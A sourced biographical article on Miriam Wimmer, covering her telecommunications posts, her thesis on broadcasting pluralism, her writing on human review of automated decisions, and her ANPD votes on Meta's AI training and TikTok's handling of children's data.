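# Miriam Wimmer: career in Brazilian telecommunications, digital policy and data protection

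## Who is Miriam Wimmer, and what did she study and teach?

Miriam Wimmer is a Brazilian civil servant and law professor who works on telecommunications, digital policy and data protection. Since 2020 she has been a director of the ANPD, the country's data protection regulator. She also sat on the commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022 to draft a bill on artificial intelligence. She has made policy, enforced the law and written scholarship about its gaps.

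Wimmer began her public career in 2007 at Anatel, the national telecommunications regulator. She then moved to the Ministry of Communications, and later to the Ministry of Science, Technology, Innovation and Communications (MCTIC), which handled digital policy. Her doctoral thesis, *Direitos, Democracia e Acesso aos Meios de Comunicação de Massa* (Wimmer, 2012), described how the Ministry of Communications granted broadcasting licences while Anatel inspected the technical side.

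The LGPD is Brazil's general data protection law, Law 13,709 of 14 August 2018. It covers the handling of personal data by individuals, companies and public bodies, online or on paper. According to *Aplicabilidade da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2023), a guide by the Procuradoria-Geral do Estado de Alagoas, the state's legal office, the law aims to protect freedom, privacy and the free development of personality. The ANPD enforces the law. Its decisions are made by a Board of Directors, whose five members the president names and the Senate approves. The LGPD provided for such a regulator from the start, but Wimmer's 2021 article *Limites e possibilidades para o uso secundário de dados pessoais* dates its actual creation to November 2020, almost two months after the law took effect.

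### Degrees

Wimmer studied law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). In 2001 and 2002 she held a scholarship on the international programme of Waseda University in Tokyo and completed it with academic distinction, according to IDP's *Miriam Wimmer*, her faculty page at the Brasília law school where she teaches. GovTech Brasil dates her law degree to 2004 and her master's in public law, also from UERJ, to 2007. She took her doctorate outside law, in communication and culture policy, at the Faculty of Communication of the University of Brasília. Her biography in *Inteligência artificial e transformação digital*, the record of a 2017 panel on AI that she moderated, dates the doctorate from 2009 to 2012.

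She also holds the CIPP/E, a certificate in European data protection from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The LGPD is usually compared with European rules, and she makes that comparison repeatedly in her articles.

Wimmer held full-time public posts while working on her doctorate. IAPP's *Miriam Wimmer*, a short professional profile, lists her at Anatel from 2007 to 2011 and at the Ministry of Communications from 2011 to 2016. So she began her thesis as an official at Anatel and finished it as an official at the ministry, both of which oversee Brazilian broadcasting.

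### The thesis on television

A five-member board approved the thesis on 22 November 2012. It is about rules that require television stations to include a range of social groups and opinions. Lawyers call this variety within a single broadcaster's programming internal pluralism. External pluralism is variety among broadcasters, which states pursue through competition and limits on ownership. Wimmer asked how internal pluralism rules work in different countries, how far they get more groups on television, and which historical and political conditions accompany them.

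She looked at three kinds of rule: the *direito de antena*, a right to airtime for parties, unions and other representative organisations; content quotas, for instance for regional or independent producers; and a duty to keep the programming as a whole balanced.

The argument for having such rules comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his account, democratic decisions are legitimate when citizens can form their opinions through open debate in a public sphere. The political centre normally raises the topics that reach the public. Groups outside it can also raise topics, but only if the mass media carry their concerns to a wider audience. Since few owners control those media, Wimmer concludes that a democratic state under the rule of law must give people legal rights of access to them. Her conclusion depends on the premise about legitimacy. She acknowledges that someone with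 a more formal idea of free speech will tend to trust competition between channels instead.

In the empirical part, she compared Germany, Spain, Brazil and the United States using the same indicators, including who benefits from a rule, which stations it binds, who pays and who supervises.

| | Germany | Spain | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airtime for political parties | Yes, stations may charge | Yes, free on public television | Yes, free | No, but equal opportunities and reasonable access on commercial terms |
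| Free airtime for other significant social groups | No | Yes, on public television | No | No |
| Quotas or airtime for independent producers | Yes | Yes, under European rules | Public broadcaster only | No |
| General duty of balance | Yes | Yes | Public broadcaster only | Public television only |
| Effectiveness, as Wimmer rates it | High | Low | Low | No rules left to rate |

Germany compares well for reasons beyond the list of rules. Private broadcasters whose audiences give them a dominant influence on public opinion must give airtime to regional or independent producers. The public channels, which have their own duty of balance, drew 42.9% of the national audience in 2011. The United States tried several rules of this kind but dropped them as its regulator turned towards the market from the 1980s on. The constitutions of Spain and Brazil contain many communication rights, but these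 changed little in practice. Wimmer connects this with both countries' late exit from dictatorship and the close ties between broadcasters and politicians, many of whom own stations in Brazil.

The Brazilian rules also have limited reach because, apart from those on airtime for parties and candidates, they bind only the public broadcaster, which few people watch. Confining such duties to public television may make sense in Europe, but Wimmer doubts that it does in Brazil, where private networks hold most of the audience.

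No single factor explained the differences. Spain has a long tradition of public television, but governments used it for their own ends. Brazil has an active civil society that seldom got its way in Congress. Wimmer associates effective rules with a combination of influential civil society, a supportive legal framework, strong public television, a mature regulator and media independent of politics. She sees each country's political tradition and its understanding of the right to communicate as underlying all of these. Four countries are too few to separate so many factors, and she claims only that they occur together. She did not study how the resulting programmes affected viewers.

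Wimmer's thesis lists the concentration of regulatory powers in government departments as one sign that media and politics are too close, because such departments are, in theory, more open to political pressure. By then she worked for the Ministry of Communications, which held the licensing power in Brazil.

### Teaching and research at IDP

Wimmer is on the permanent faculty of the professional master's programme in law at IDP, a private law school in Brasília, and has taught as a guest elsewhere. Datasphere's *Miriam Wimmer*, a profile from a fellowship programme in which she is a senior fellow, lists her graduate courses as Regulation of New Technologies, Personal Data Protection, and Legal Research Methodologies. She also researches data protection and fundamental rights, and the ethics and law of AI, at CEDIS, the school's centre for law, internet and society.

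According to the same profile, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee gave her its award for distinction in internet governance in 2020, she received a "Leading Voice for a Digital Brazil" recognition in 2021, and the publication Global Data Review put her on its Women in Data list in 2022.

### Personal data inside the state

Wimmer submitted her article on the secondary use of data to the journal in September 2020, before the ANPD existed. Secondary use means using personal data for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting them. The LGPD has little detail on when one public body may reuse another's data in this way, and Brazilian scholars had written little about it, so she relied mostly on foreign literature.

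Wimmer's article drew its cases from the Covid-19 pandemic. Mobile operators provided anonymous, aggregated location data for "heat maps" of crowds, which twelve states and fourteen city governments were using when she finished the article. Provisional Measure 954, a presidential decree with the immediate force of law, went further by ordering telecommunications companies to share data with the national statistics institute, IBGE, for telephone surveys. Ruling on challenges to the measure on 7 May 2020, the Supreme Court recognised the protection of personal data as a separate right. It then applied that idea to data sharing between the intelligence agency and the traffic department.

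Wimmer reads these decisions as establishing that Brazilian law gives public bodies no blanket permission to share personal data with each other. She sides with critics of the idea that the government is a single informational unit. Under that idea, a citizen who gives data to one office has in effect given them to all, so sharing the data needs no further justification. If the critics are right, each transfer must be justified.

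She proposes to look for the ground in a fixed order:

1. Is the new purpose compatible with the original one? If so, that can justify the sharing.
2. If it is not, has the person given a new authorisation, or does a specific legal provision allow the use?
3. Whatever the ground, the state has to follow the principles of data protection, inform the people affected and put safeguards in place, both in substance and in procedure.

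An official who reads "compatible" loosely could bring back most of the free flow that the baseline rules out. A specific legal provision is no guarantee either, since Provisional Measure 954 was one and still ended up before the Supreme Court. The safeguards in the last step therefore matter more than their position suggests.

### Human review of automated decisions

Wimmer was already a director of the ANPD in 2021, when she published an article with Danilo Doneda, the director of CEDIS, who had coordinated the draft bill on which the LGPD is based. *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas* (Wimmer and Doneda, 2021) examines when a human has to take part in a decision that an AI system makes. It opens with the example of a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball.

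That is a familiar kind of failure. Bad training data and programming errors cause many others like it, and better engineering can reduce them. The article also describes a different kind of failure, which is handing a machine a decision that ought to depend on compassion, values or a contestable sense of right and wrong. A low error rate does not settle whether a machine should make such a decision. The clearest example is an autonomous weapon, on which Wimmer had written a separate book chapter. Even if the weapon chose its targets as accurately as the law of war demands, one could still ask whether it is acceptable to leave a killing to something that cannot recognise human dignity. The article raises similar questions about prison sentences and the allocation of hospital beds.

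The European Union's data protection regulation bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD instead lets people ask for a review of automated decisions that affect their interests, without saying how serious the effect must be or who does the reviewing. The original text required a natural person to do the review. A provisional measure removed that requirement in 2018, and Congress put a version of it back. The president vetoed that version on the ground that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would hurt the supply of credit. Whether one machine may review another's decision has been in dispute ever since. Wimmer and Doneda expressly decline to offer a definitive reading, perhaps because one of them helped to run the body that enforces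 the law.

They offer two considerations for judging whether a decision needs a human. The first is its consequences, including the effect on fundamental rights, the risk of discrimination, and whether the result can be undone, since a right to review is worth little after irreversible harm. The second is whether the decision turns on values or perceptions that a machine in principle cannot know. They add that the presence of a human proves little by itself. The reviewer may be unable to follow an opaque system, may have too many cases to examine, or may find it too hard to justify departing from a recommendation that everyone assumes is more accurate.

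Their more contestable claim is that certain features of a system can partly make up for its "humanity deficit" and justify lighter human involvement. They name transparency (including explanations that people can understand), a low potential impact on rights, and the ability of affected people to adjust the system themselves. They see human review as a means to legitimate, reliable, fair and intelligible decisions, and argue that the law need not always require it where other means achieve this.

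This is in tension with the first half, in which human involvement could be an ethical requirement in itself. If a prison sentence needs a human judge because of the kind of decision it is, transparency cannot replace the judge. The article reduces the tension by grading decisions according to risk. The greater the potential effect on rights, the more specific the human role must be, and the riskiest decisions should not be automated at all. This works when morally difficult decisions also have grave consequences, but it offers less guidance on morally delicate decisions with modest effects.

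Self-adjustment is the weakest of the substitutes. The article cites Milano and colleagues, who object that such controls leave users responsible for protecting their own rights. Wimmer and Doneda object similarly to relying on rights to review and explanation, which put a heavy burden on the individual and may come too late. They therefore want the debate to include the governance and supervision of automated systems, with the degree of control depending on the risk to the people affected.

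## What did she do in telecommunications and digital policy before 2020?

Wimmer worked on telecommunications and digital policy for thirteen years before she became a data protection regulator. In *Parecer (SF) Nº 15, de 2020*, Senator Jaques Wagner (2020) outlines her career for the Senate committee that examined her nomination to the ANPD. He lists her work at a private law firm, where she was a trainee and then an associate from February 2003 to October 2005, followed by her public posts.

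| Start | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Anatel | Staff of the agency's presidency |
| May 2007 | Anatel | Adviser to the agency's legal office |
| April 2008 | Anatel | Adviser to the executive superintendence |
| January 2011 | Ministry of Communications | Director, Department of Telecommunications Services and Universal Access |
| July 2016 | MCTIC | Director of Sectoral Policies and Programmes in Information and Communication Technologies |
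| January 2019 | MCTIC | Director of Telecommunications Services |
| July 2020 | Ministry of Communications | Director of Telecommunications Policy and Regulatory Monitoring |

In her last three years at Anatel she also coordinated a national commission on telecommunications development. Anatel seconded her to the ministry in 2011, but she remained in the agency's career service. She represented the ministry in government discussions of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and companies. She also represented it in discussions of a data protection bill that the Ministry of Justice was drafting, so she knew the subject years before the LGPD. Wagner does not record what she argued in either case.

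Wimmer later changed ministries twice because the federal government reorganised them. In 2016 the government merged the Ministry of Communications with the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation to form the MCTIC. Wimmer moved to the new ministry's Secretariat of Informatics Policy and became a substitute member of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, on which government, business, academia and civil society have seats. In 2020 the government split the MCTIC, and she returned to a separate Ministry of Communications. She left telecommunications only for the two and a half years from July 2016, when she worked on digital policy.

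Her biographies differ on several details. Wagner says Wimmer entered public service in 2006, after coming fifth in the competition for Anatel's career service, while IDP gives the year as 2007. She probably passed the competition in one year and started work in the next. IAPP places her at the MCTIC until 2020 and leaves out her last months at the Ministry of Communications. In 2018 both she and GovTech Brasil gave her title as director of policies for digital transformation, which Wagner does not mention.

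Sources also disagree about her post when the president nominated her in October 2020. Palhares and Guedes (2020), in *Diretores da ANPD são nomeados*, a law firm's note, call her director of telecommunications services at the Ministry of Communications. Wagner gives that title to her previous post, at the MCTIC, and places her in telecommunications policy and regulatory monitoring from July. His account is more detailed and comes from the official file on her nomination. Palhares and Guedes may have combined her old title with her new ministry.

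### The bill on mobile telephony

Wimmer's presentation on Bill 1,407/2015 gives a good idea of her work as a telecommunications official. She gave it to the science, technology and communication committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Her slides, Ministério das Comunicações' *Audiência Pública* (2015), are dated 3 December 2015 on the cover, but the Chamber files them under a hearing in May 2016. They include figures from January and April 2016, so she cannot have shown this version in December. *Telefonia móvel no Brasil* (Kern, 2016), the telecommunications industry's presentation at the same hearing, gives the date as 31 May. The December date could come from an older file. Another Chamber committee held a hearing on telephone services that day, according to the cover of *Serviços de telefonia no Brasil* (Kern, 2015).

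The bill concerned the legal regime for mobile telephony. Brazil's General Telecommunications Law of 1997 sets out two regimes. Under the public regime, a company holds a concession from the state and must work towards making the service available to everyone, including people who are unprofitable to serve. This goal is called universal service. The state controls the company's prices, and the assets needed to keep the service running return to the state when the concession ends. Under the private regime, a company needs only an authorisation, has more freedom to set its prices, and keeps its assets.

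Fixed telephony was the only service under the public regime, and mobile telephony had always been under the private one. Wimmer's questions to the deputies imply that the bill would have moved some or all mobile telephony into the public regime. Mobile companies would then have needed concessions, with universal service duties, controlled prices and assets that reverted to the state.

Much of her presentation was about how heavily the state already regulated mobile companies under the private regime. The law let the state attach conditions to an authorisation if they were necessary and suitable for a specific public purpose. It also required auction winners to give something in return, in proportion to the economic advantage they gained. Anatel used this power to write coverage targets into the terms of its radio frequency auctions. It also regulated the charges companies paid to connect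 calls to each other's networks.

Service quality, another of her examples, shows how the ministry and the regulator divided the work, with the government choosing the aim and Anatel writing the enforceable rules. A presidential decree of 2011 gave Anatel until 31 October of that year to set broadband standards, including minimum and average speeds. Anatel then issued a regulation on the quality of mobile services and set up a programme to measure mobile broadband.

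The 3G auction of 2007 required companies to cover every municipality with more than 100,000 inhabitants by May 2013. They also had to cover 20% of municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants by the same date, 75% by June 2016 and all of them by December 2019. The 4G auction of 2012 required coverage first in the host cities of the 2013 Confederations Cup, and then in all municipalities with more than 30,000 inhabitants by the end of 2017. A rural part of that auction required voice and data coverage within 30 kilometres of the seat of every municipality, and free broadband for the rural public schools in that area.

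According to Anatel data that Wimmer presented, 3G networks covered 95.9% of Brazil's population and 4G networks 55.1% by April 2016. The country had 181.4 million mobile broadband connections in January of that year.

These figures are high for a service without universal service duties, but they measure the people covered, not the territory. Under the 3G rules, a municipality counted as served once a network covered 80% of the urban area of its main district, even if its outlying districts had no coverage. Companies had no duty to cover those districts. MCTIC's *Estratégia Brasileira para a Transformação Digital* (2018), the digital strategy on which Wimmer later worked, reported that 2,012 of the 4,717 outlying districts had no mobile antenna, though only 11% of people in outlying districts lived in those 2,012. Auction targets had brought the networks to most Brazilians but had left out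 the places where a universal service duty would have mattered most.

Wimmer told the deputies that the executive could create a service under the public regime without a change in the law. This made the bill legally unnecessary, although deputies might still have wanted to force the change on a government that had not made it. She then asked, without answering, whether anyone would bid for a mobile concession, what the benefits would be, and how it would affect competition. Her emphasis on what auctions had already achieved suggests that she doubted the bill, but she did not tell the committee to reject it.

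She ended by calling it a paradox that the only service under the public regime, and so the only one with legal tools for universal service, had stagnated because the public had moved on to other services. The subscriber numbers are consistent with this. Speaking for Anatel at the same hearing, Morais (2016) reported in *Serviço Móvel Pessoal (SMP) no Brasil* that there were 43 million fixed telephone lines and 258 million mobile ones at the end of 2015. In the MCTIC's series for 2010 to 2016, fixed lines stayed between 41 million and just over 44 million, while fixed broadband connections rose from 15 million to 26.6 million.

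*PL 3453 2015* (2015), another bill in the Chamber, contained a similar diagnosis. The fixed-line concessions covered a voice service of up to 64 kilobits per second, and when Congress passed the 1997 law, it mainly wanted to bring that service to everyone. More than seventeen years after privatisation, consumers clearly preferred services that carried broadband.

The paradox could support either regime. One could conclude that the tools for universal service should extend to mobile telephony because the public had moved there, as Bill 1,407/2015 apparently proposed, or that the public regime had outlived its purpose and auction targets could achieve universal service instead. Kern argued for the private regime because mobile networks needed a great deal of capital and a competitive market, and pointed to 29 billion reais of investment in 2015. That figure shows that companies invested under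 the private regime, but not how much they would have invested under the public regime.

Congress eventually loosened the public regime instead of extending it. In 2019 the Senate passed a bill that let fixed-line companies exchange their concessions for authorisations. The bill also removed the requirement to provide fixed telephony under the public regime, according to Informe Manaus' *Senado aprova a nova lei das teles que vai a sanção*.

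### The digital strategy

Wimmer's main work in her years away from telecommunications was E-Digital, the Brazilian Strategy for Digital Transformation. It began with a recommendation from the president's economic and social council. The president then ordered a long-term plan for the digital economy, to be finished by the end of 2017. In February 2017 the MCTIC set up a working group of several ministries, with five subgroups on infrastructure, digital government, research, security and trust, and the digital economy. The group met nine times and its subgroups 25 times. The work also included a survey of 130 specialists and four public seminars, the first on privacy and data protection.

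The ministry put a draft out for public consultation from 1 August to 20 September 2017. More than 2,000 people opened it online, and over 700 individuals and organisations sent comments. The government approved the revised text in March 2018 through a decree and a ministerial order.

The result was a list of 100 actions. Some were meant to create the conditions for digital change, such as networks, research, trust, education and international engagement. The others dealt with the economy and government. Each chapter had a diagnosis, an aim, actions and indicators. The government also wanted Brazil to rise well above its 80th place among 137 countries in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index within five years.

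AI had a modest place in the strategy, which named it as one of ten fields in which the state should encourage research and modernise production, alongside microelectronics, sensors and cryptography. The strategy also called for training professionals in AI and other new technologies, assessing the social and economic effects of disruptive technologies such as AI, and proposing policies to reduce the harm and increase the benefits. These measures were not a dedicated AI policy. When the government published the text of its later AI strategy in the official gazette, Diário Oficial da União (2021), it credited E-Digital with having already pointed to the importance of treating AI as a priority, which is a generous reading of these measures.

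Wimmer's contribution to E-Digital is harder to establish. IDP credits her with coordinating its preparation. In 2018, GovTech Brasil said only that her responsibilities included "supporting" the strategy's design and implementation. Wagner does not mention the strategy in his account of her career.

Official documents make it plausible that Wimmer had a coordinating role in Brazil's digital transformation strategy. The MCTIC led the working group, and its Secretariat of Informatics Policy, where she was a director, coordinated it. The slides that introduced the draft in August 2017, Secretaria de Política de Informática's *Estratégia Brasileira para a Transformação Digital* (2017), came from a department whose name is a shortened form of her department's name. The strategy's opening page lists the president, the minister and the heads of the ministry's secretariats, but no directors. She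 probably ran much of the process from the level below the secretariat heads. The ministries in the working group decided what to propose, so the strategy is poor evidence of her own opinions.

### Early work on AI

While the ministry was drafting E-Digital, Wimmer proposed and moderated a workshop on AI at the 2017 Brazilian Internet Forum. Wimmer opened it with questions under five themes:

- **Work and income:** Should employment policy already prepare for rapid effects on jobs, or were these a distant prospect that sensational studies exaggerated?
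- **Competitiveness and sovereignty:** Could falling far behind in AI endanger the country's sovereignty in practice?
- **Education and training:** Were Brazilian schools and universities able to prepare people for the jobs that AI would create?
- **Research and development:** Could Brazil train data scientists and keep them, given the worldwide competition to hire them?
- **Ethics, responsibility and regulation:** Would small adjustments to Brazilian law be enough once automated decisions became routine, or did it need large changes?

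As moderator, she asked these questions without answering them. The workshop's report attributes only two remarks to her by name. She said that the definition of AI was very controversial and that AI was already part of people's lives. Some replies about government policy, including one that mentioned the forthcoming digital strategy, may also be hers, but the report doesn't name the speaker.

The four panellists were more opinionated. André Rauen, an economist at the government research institute IPEA, argued that however advanced AI was, companies would adopt it only if the benefits outweighed the costs, so a pasta factory without internet access in the rural Northeast would have little reason to. Marco Konopacki of ITS Rio, a technology and society institute, worried that rich countries were concentrating data and power, and criticised cuts to the MCTIC's budget. Isabela Abreu, an entrepreneur,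 saw room for start-ups alongside the large technology companies. Marília Monteiro of the Mozilla Foundation warned that machines could learn prejudices from the culture and context around them, and wanted the learning process examined for justice, equity and transparency.

Wimmer raised Monteiro's concerns the following year in her own presentation on ethics, responsibility and regulation, *Inteligência Artificial e Inclusão* (November 2018). She asked whether the way machines learn carried risks, and answered with the words culture, context and bias. Her key issues also included justice, equity, transparency, privacy, security and consumer protection, all of which Monteiro had named. Wimmer added others, among them responsibility, prevention and "human determination", the idea that people should keep control over decisions. The close overlap suggests that the workshop influenced her, although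 both women could have drawn on the same literature.

Her examples were predictive policing, employment, government and the courts, and war. She then asked how far existing laws on data protection, civil liability, intellectual property and competition could apply to AI. Monteiro had pointed out at the 2017 workshop that Brazil had no general data protection law, but Congress had since passed the LGPD, and Wimmer could then put data protection first among the existing frameworks. She also asked what government, companies and civil society should each do. For policy, she relied on E-Digital and quoted its plans for research, training and a study of AI's effects.

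She made a similar argument at a government seminar on AI in Brasília, after E-Digital's launch but before Brazil had a national AI strategy. Luís Lamb, a computer scientist and state secretary for innovation in Rio Grande do Sul, called such a strategy very urgent. Wimmer, representing the ministry, pointed out that E-Digital already dealt with AI to some extent. According to W Radio Brasil, she also said that autonomous systems raised questions about ethics and about people's right to a review of automated decisions, the subject of her later article with Doneda.

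### The national AI strategy and the OECD

Wimmer was director of telecommunications services at the MCTIC when the ministry held a public consultation on the national AI strategy. The consultation ran from 12 December 2019 to 2 March 2020, according to ITS Rio's *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2020). Idec's *Síntese da contribuição para consulta pública*, a consumer association's summary of its comments, attributes the consultation to the ministry's Telecommunications Secretariat. Wimmer may therefore have been close to the work, but this evidence is circumstantial, and the official record does not show that she worked on the strategy.

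The documents that name an official in connection with the AI strategy point to Gontijo, not Wimmer. Gontijo, a director in the ministry's innovation secretariat, represented the ministry at a Chamber hearing on AI in April 2019 (Gontijo, 2019). He also presented the finished strategy, which his *Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial* dates to a ministerial order of 6 April 2021. By then Wimmer was at the ANPD. Wagner's detailed list of her posts includes no role in the strategy.

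There is also no evidence that she sat on an expert group on AI at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that adopted principles for AI in 2019. The OECD names neither Wimmer nor any delegate from Brazil among the participants in AIGO, the group that helped prepare those principles. OECD's *Thiago Guimarães Moraes* lists a specialist on the ANPD's staff as a member of three later groups, on AI risk, AI incidents, and AI and privacy.

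## How did she reach the ANPD's board, and what has she done there?

Wimmer joined the ANPD's first Board of Directors in November 2020, leaving a telecommunications policy post at the Ministry of Communications. She has served two terms, with a 40-day gap between them. The second ends on 15 December 2026.

### Two appointments

After the president nominates a director, a Senate committee questions the nominee in public and votes. The full Senate then votes, and the official gazette publishes the appointment. Candidates need an unblemished reputation, recognised knowledge of the field, a suitable degree and enough experience, such as ten years in senior management or four in teaching or research. Wimmer listed these criteria in ANPD's *VOTO Nº 3/2026/GABDIR1/CD* (2026), her vote on filling vacancies on the board. People who cannot serve include ministers, legislators, recent campaign workers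 and anyone with a stake in a regulated company.

These criteria come from the general law on regulatory agencies. The ANPD became such an agency only in September 2025, through a provisional measure cited in *VOTO Nº 49/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (Miola, 2025). In 2020, the president nominated Wimmer under the LGPD instead.

The ANPD's first five directors received terms of two, three, four, five and six years so that their seats would not all fall vacant at once. Wimmer had the two-year term, and Waldemar Ortunho, the first president, had the six-year one. Her second term was for four years, so both seats were likely to fall vacant close together in 2026.

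The Senate recorded her two nominations in *Mensagem (SF) n° 74, de 2020* and *Mensagem (SF) n° 84, de 2022*.

| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination reached the Senate | 16 October 2020 | 21 November 2022 |
| Committee rapporteur | Jaques Wagner | Esperidião Amin |
| Infrastructure committee | 13 to 1, on 19 October | 17 to 1, on 23 November |
| Full Senate | 46 to 5, on 20 October | 44 to 1, on 23 November |
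| Appointment published | 6 November 2020 | 16 December 2022 |
| Length | Two years | Four years |

Jair Bolsonaro was president both times. Wagner, who recommended that the committee go ahead with the first nomination, belonged to the Workers' Party, which opposed Bolsonaro. Few senators of any party voted against her.

Her first term ended on 6 November 2022, according to IAPP's *ANPD seeks to fill director vacancy*. Ortunho praised her "mastery, competence, commitment", but the president could have nominated someone else. The Senate accounted for only two days of the 40-day gap that followed. It received her nomination 15 days after the term ended, and after it approved her, the government took another 23 days to publish the appointment.

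The first board also drew criticism because it included military officers, among them Ortunho, a reserve army colonel. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, recalls that their presence was controversial in a body meant to protect fundamental rights. The ANPD supervises how the state uses personal data, so its independence from the state matters.

Neither Wimmer nor Ortunho seems to have answered this criticism directly. When asked about expertise in general in 2021, Wimmer said that the directors' varied legal, technical, public and private backgrounds had been "extremely valuable" in building the ANPD. In *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes* (Motta, 2026), Ortunho responded to accusations of censorship by saying that the ANPD was a body of the state, and he attributed the accusations to opponents of its supervisory work.

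### Her account of the ANPD's priorities

The ANPD could not impose penalties under the LGPD until 1 August 2021. Before that date, Duball asked her in *Wimmer discusses ANPD's LGPD buildup, priorities* whether guidance or enforcement would do more to make organisations comply. She wanted a middle ground, but most of her answer was about guidance. She said that changing Brazil's privacy culture was "perhaps our most important mission" because the country lacked Europe's long history of privacy laws and institutions.

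Wimmer did not promise quick fines. The ANPD still had to write its rules for calculating them, assess the rules' impact and hold a public consultation. The law also required it to hear a full defence and to consider an offender's good faith and internal safeguards. Because of these requirements, a slow start to enforcement was predictable regardless of what the directors wanted.

She also explained that rules on sending data abroad would have to wait because the board wanted to deal with urgent domestic questions first and start formal work on transfers in the first half of 2022. The ANPD issued the regulation on 23 August 2024, according to *Brazil Amps Up Enforcement of Data Protection Law* (2024), a paper by the law firm Jones Day.

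In October 2023 Wimmer reviewed the ANPD's first three years in a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies. Her slides, *Balanço dos primeiros três anos da ANPD*, include figures from the ANPD's monitoring report for 2022. The ANPD had received 2,313 complaints and petitions since January 2021, 1,045 of them in 2022. Digital platforms and finance were among the sectors people complained about most. Organisations had reported 636 security incidents, 473 of them in 2022, and the most common kind was ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. The ANPD had finished 16 inspections, and had 13 inspections and nine sanction cases under way.

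The slides also show that rulemaking was slow. The ANPD had completed four of the ten items on its first regulatory agenda and two of the 20 on its agenda for 2023 and 2024. Staff were still researching the items on AI and on data sharing between public bodies.

### The order against Meta

Wimmer's best-documented decision is Vote 11/2024, on Meta's use of personal data to train generative AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train on people's public posts, including photographs and videos. Facebook alone had 102 million active users in Brazil. The ANPD's inspection staff proposed an immediate suspension. Wimmer, as rapporteur, agreed, and the board adopted her reasoning in an order published on 2 July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*.

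The order was a preventive measure, so it required only signs of a violation and a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair, not proof that Meta had broken the law. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) quotes Wimmer's finding of "strong indications" that the training had no valid legal ground.

The LGPD lets an organisation handle personal data only on grounds listed in the law. Meta relied on legitimate interest, which can justify using data without consent if the organisation needs them for a lawful purpose and people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Wimmer objected that this ground does not cover sensitive data, such as those about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. Photographs, recordings and posts can reveal this kind of information.

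Even if no sensitive data had been involved, Meta would have had to respect people's reasonable expectations. They had posted mostly to keep in touch with family and friends, often years earlier, and could not have foreseen that a company would train AI on their posts. In her 2020 article, Wimmer had applied a similar test to data sharing within government.

Her point about sensitive data matters for many companies besides Meta. If a photograph counts as sensitive whenever it might reveal someone's religion, companies could hardly ever rely on legitimate interest to use a large collection of social media posts. A narrower reading would cover only data that are about religion or another listed subject, and would let companies use much more data on that ground. The preliminary order did not settle how far the category extends.

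The vote also dealt with how Meta had informed people. Users in the European Union received emails and notifications in the apps, while Brazilians had to find the change in Meta's privacy centre. Europeans could object in three clicks, but Lima and Augustini's *O caso ANPD v. Meta* describes an eight-step process for Brazilians, ending with a form in which they had to justify their objection. Wimmer noted that the ANPD had already told Meta in 2021, in a case about WhatsApp, to make people's rights easier to exercise. People without a Meta account were even worse off, since their data could appear in other people's posts.

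Her remaining objection concerned children and adolescents, whose data organisations may use only in the minor's best interest. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit them and offered no specific safeguards. Lima and Augustini read the vote as requiring a parent's consent. The Future of Privacy Forum instead says a company can rely on legitimate interest to use minors' data if it documents how it weighed their interests against its own. On that reading, Meta could in principle have fixed the problem without asking parents.

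The order set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. Wimmer said a higher court had used the same amount in cases involving Meta. Meta called the order a setback for innovation that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. She replied that innovation could not come "at any cost" and that the ANPD had to act when it found violations, Congresso em Foco reported.

Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation, called the decision legally sound and an important precedent. Meta had already halted similar plans in the European Union in June, after the Irish regulator objected, and the law firm Jones Day thought that the ANPD was "piggybacking" on European action. The firm also doubted that the ANPD had the resources to find such cases without a complaint or a foreign precedent. Idec, a consumer association, had complained about Meta. This suggests that the ANPD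 depended on others to notice the problem, though it does not weaken Wimmer's legal argument.

Meta asked the board to reconsider. On 10 July the directors, this time following a vote by Joacil Rael, kept the suspension in place because the company had promised changes without giving dates or evidence. They gave Meta five more working days to present a plan. On 30 August they accepted the plan and lifted the suspension, except for the data of people under 18.

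Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new use of their data, and to give users and non-users an easier way to object. It also promised to replace identifying details with codes or similar substitutes before training, and to guard against attempts to re-identify people. The notifications began on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

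This fixed the unclear notices and long forms but did not answer Wimmer's main argument. A notice in 2024 cannot change what someone expected when posting a photograph in 2015, or make legitimate interest a valid ground for using sensitive data. The board left that question to the full inspection. It also did not explain what would happen to any data Meta had used before the suspension. Adults who did not want their posts in the training data still had to object themselves, although Wimmer and Doneda had warned in 2021 against placing such a burden on individuals.

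### TikTok and her other votes

At the end of 2024 Wimmer became rapporteur for part of a case about TikTok, whose handling of children's data the ANPD had been inspecting since March 2021. Inspectors found that TikTok's service for watching videos without an account collected children's data without a legal ground or an effective age check. On 1 November 2024 the head of inspection ordered TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to suspend that service in Brazil. On 20 December the board upheld the suspension but allowed more time to prove compliance (Coutinho, 2026, *VOTO Nº 4/2026/GABDIR3/CD/ANPD*).

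ByteDance then asked the board to accept its own version of the service, or to discuss it as part of a wider compliance plan. The ANPD assigned the request to Wimmer by lot on 23 December (ANPD, *Voto 32*, 2024). Two other directors voted, and both followed her (ANPD, *ATA DE CIRCUITO DELIBERATIVO Nº 33/2024*, 2025). The suspension evidently stayed in force. Sabbat (2025), in *VOTO Nº 6/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, treated a request to revoke it as moot because the company had declared that it was complying.

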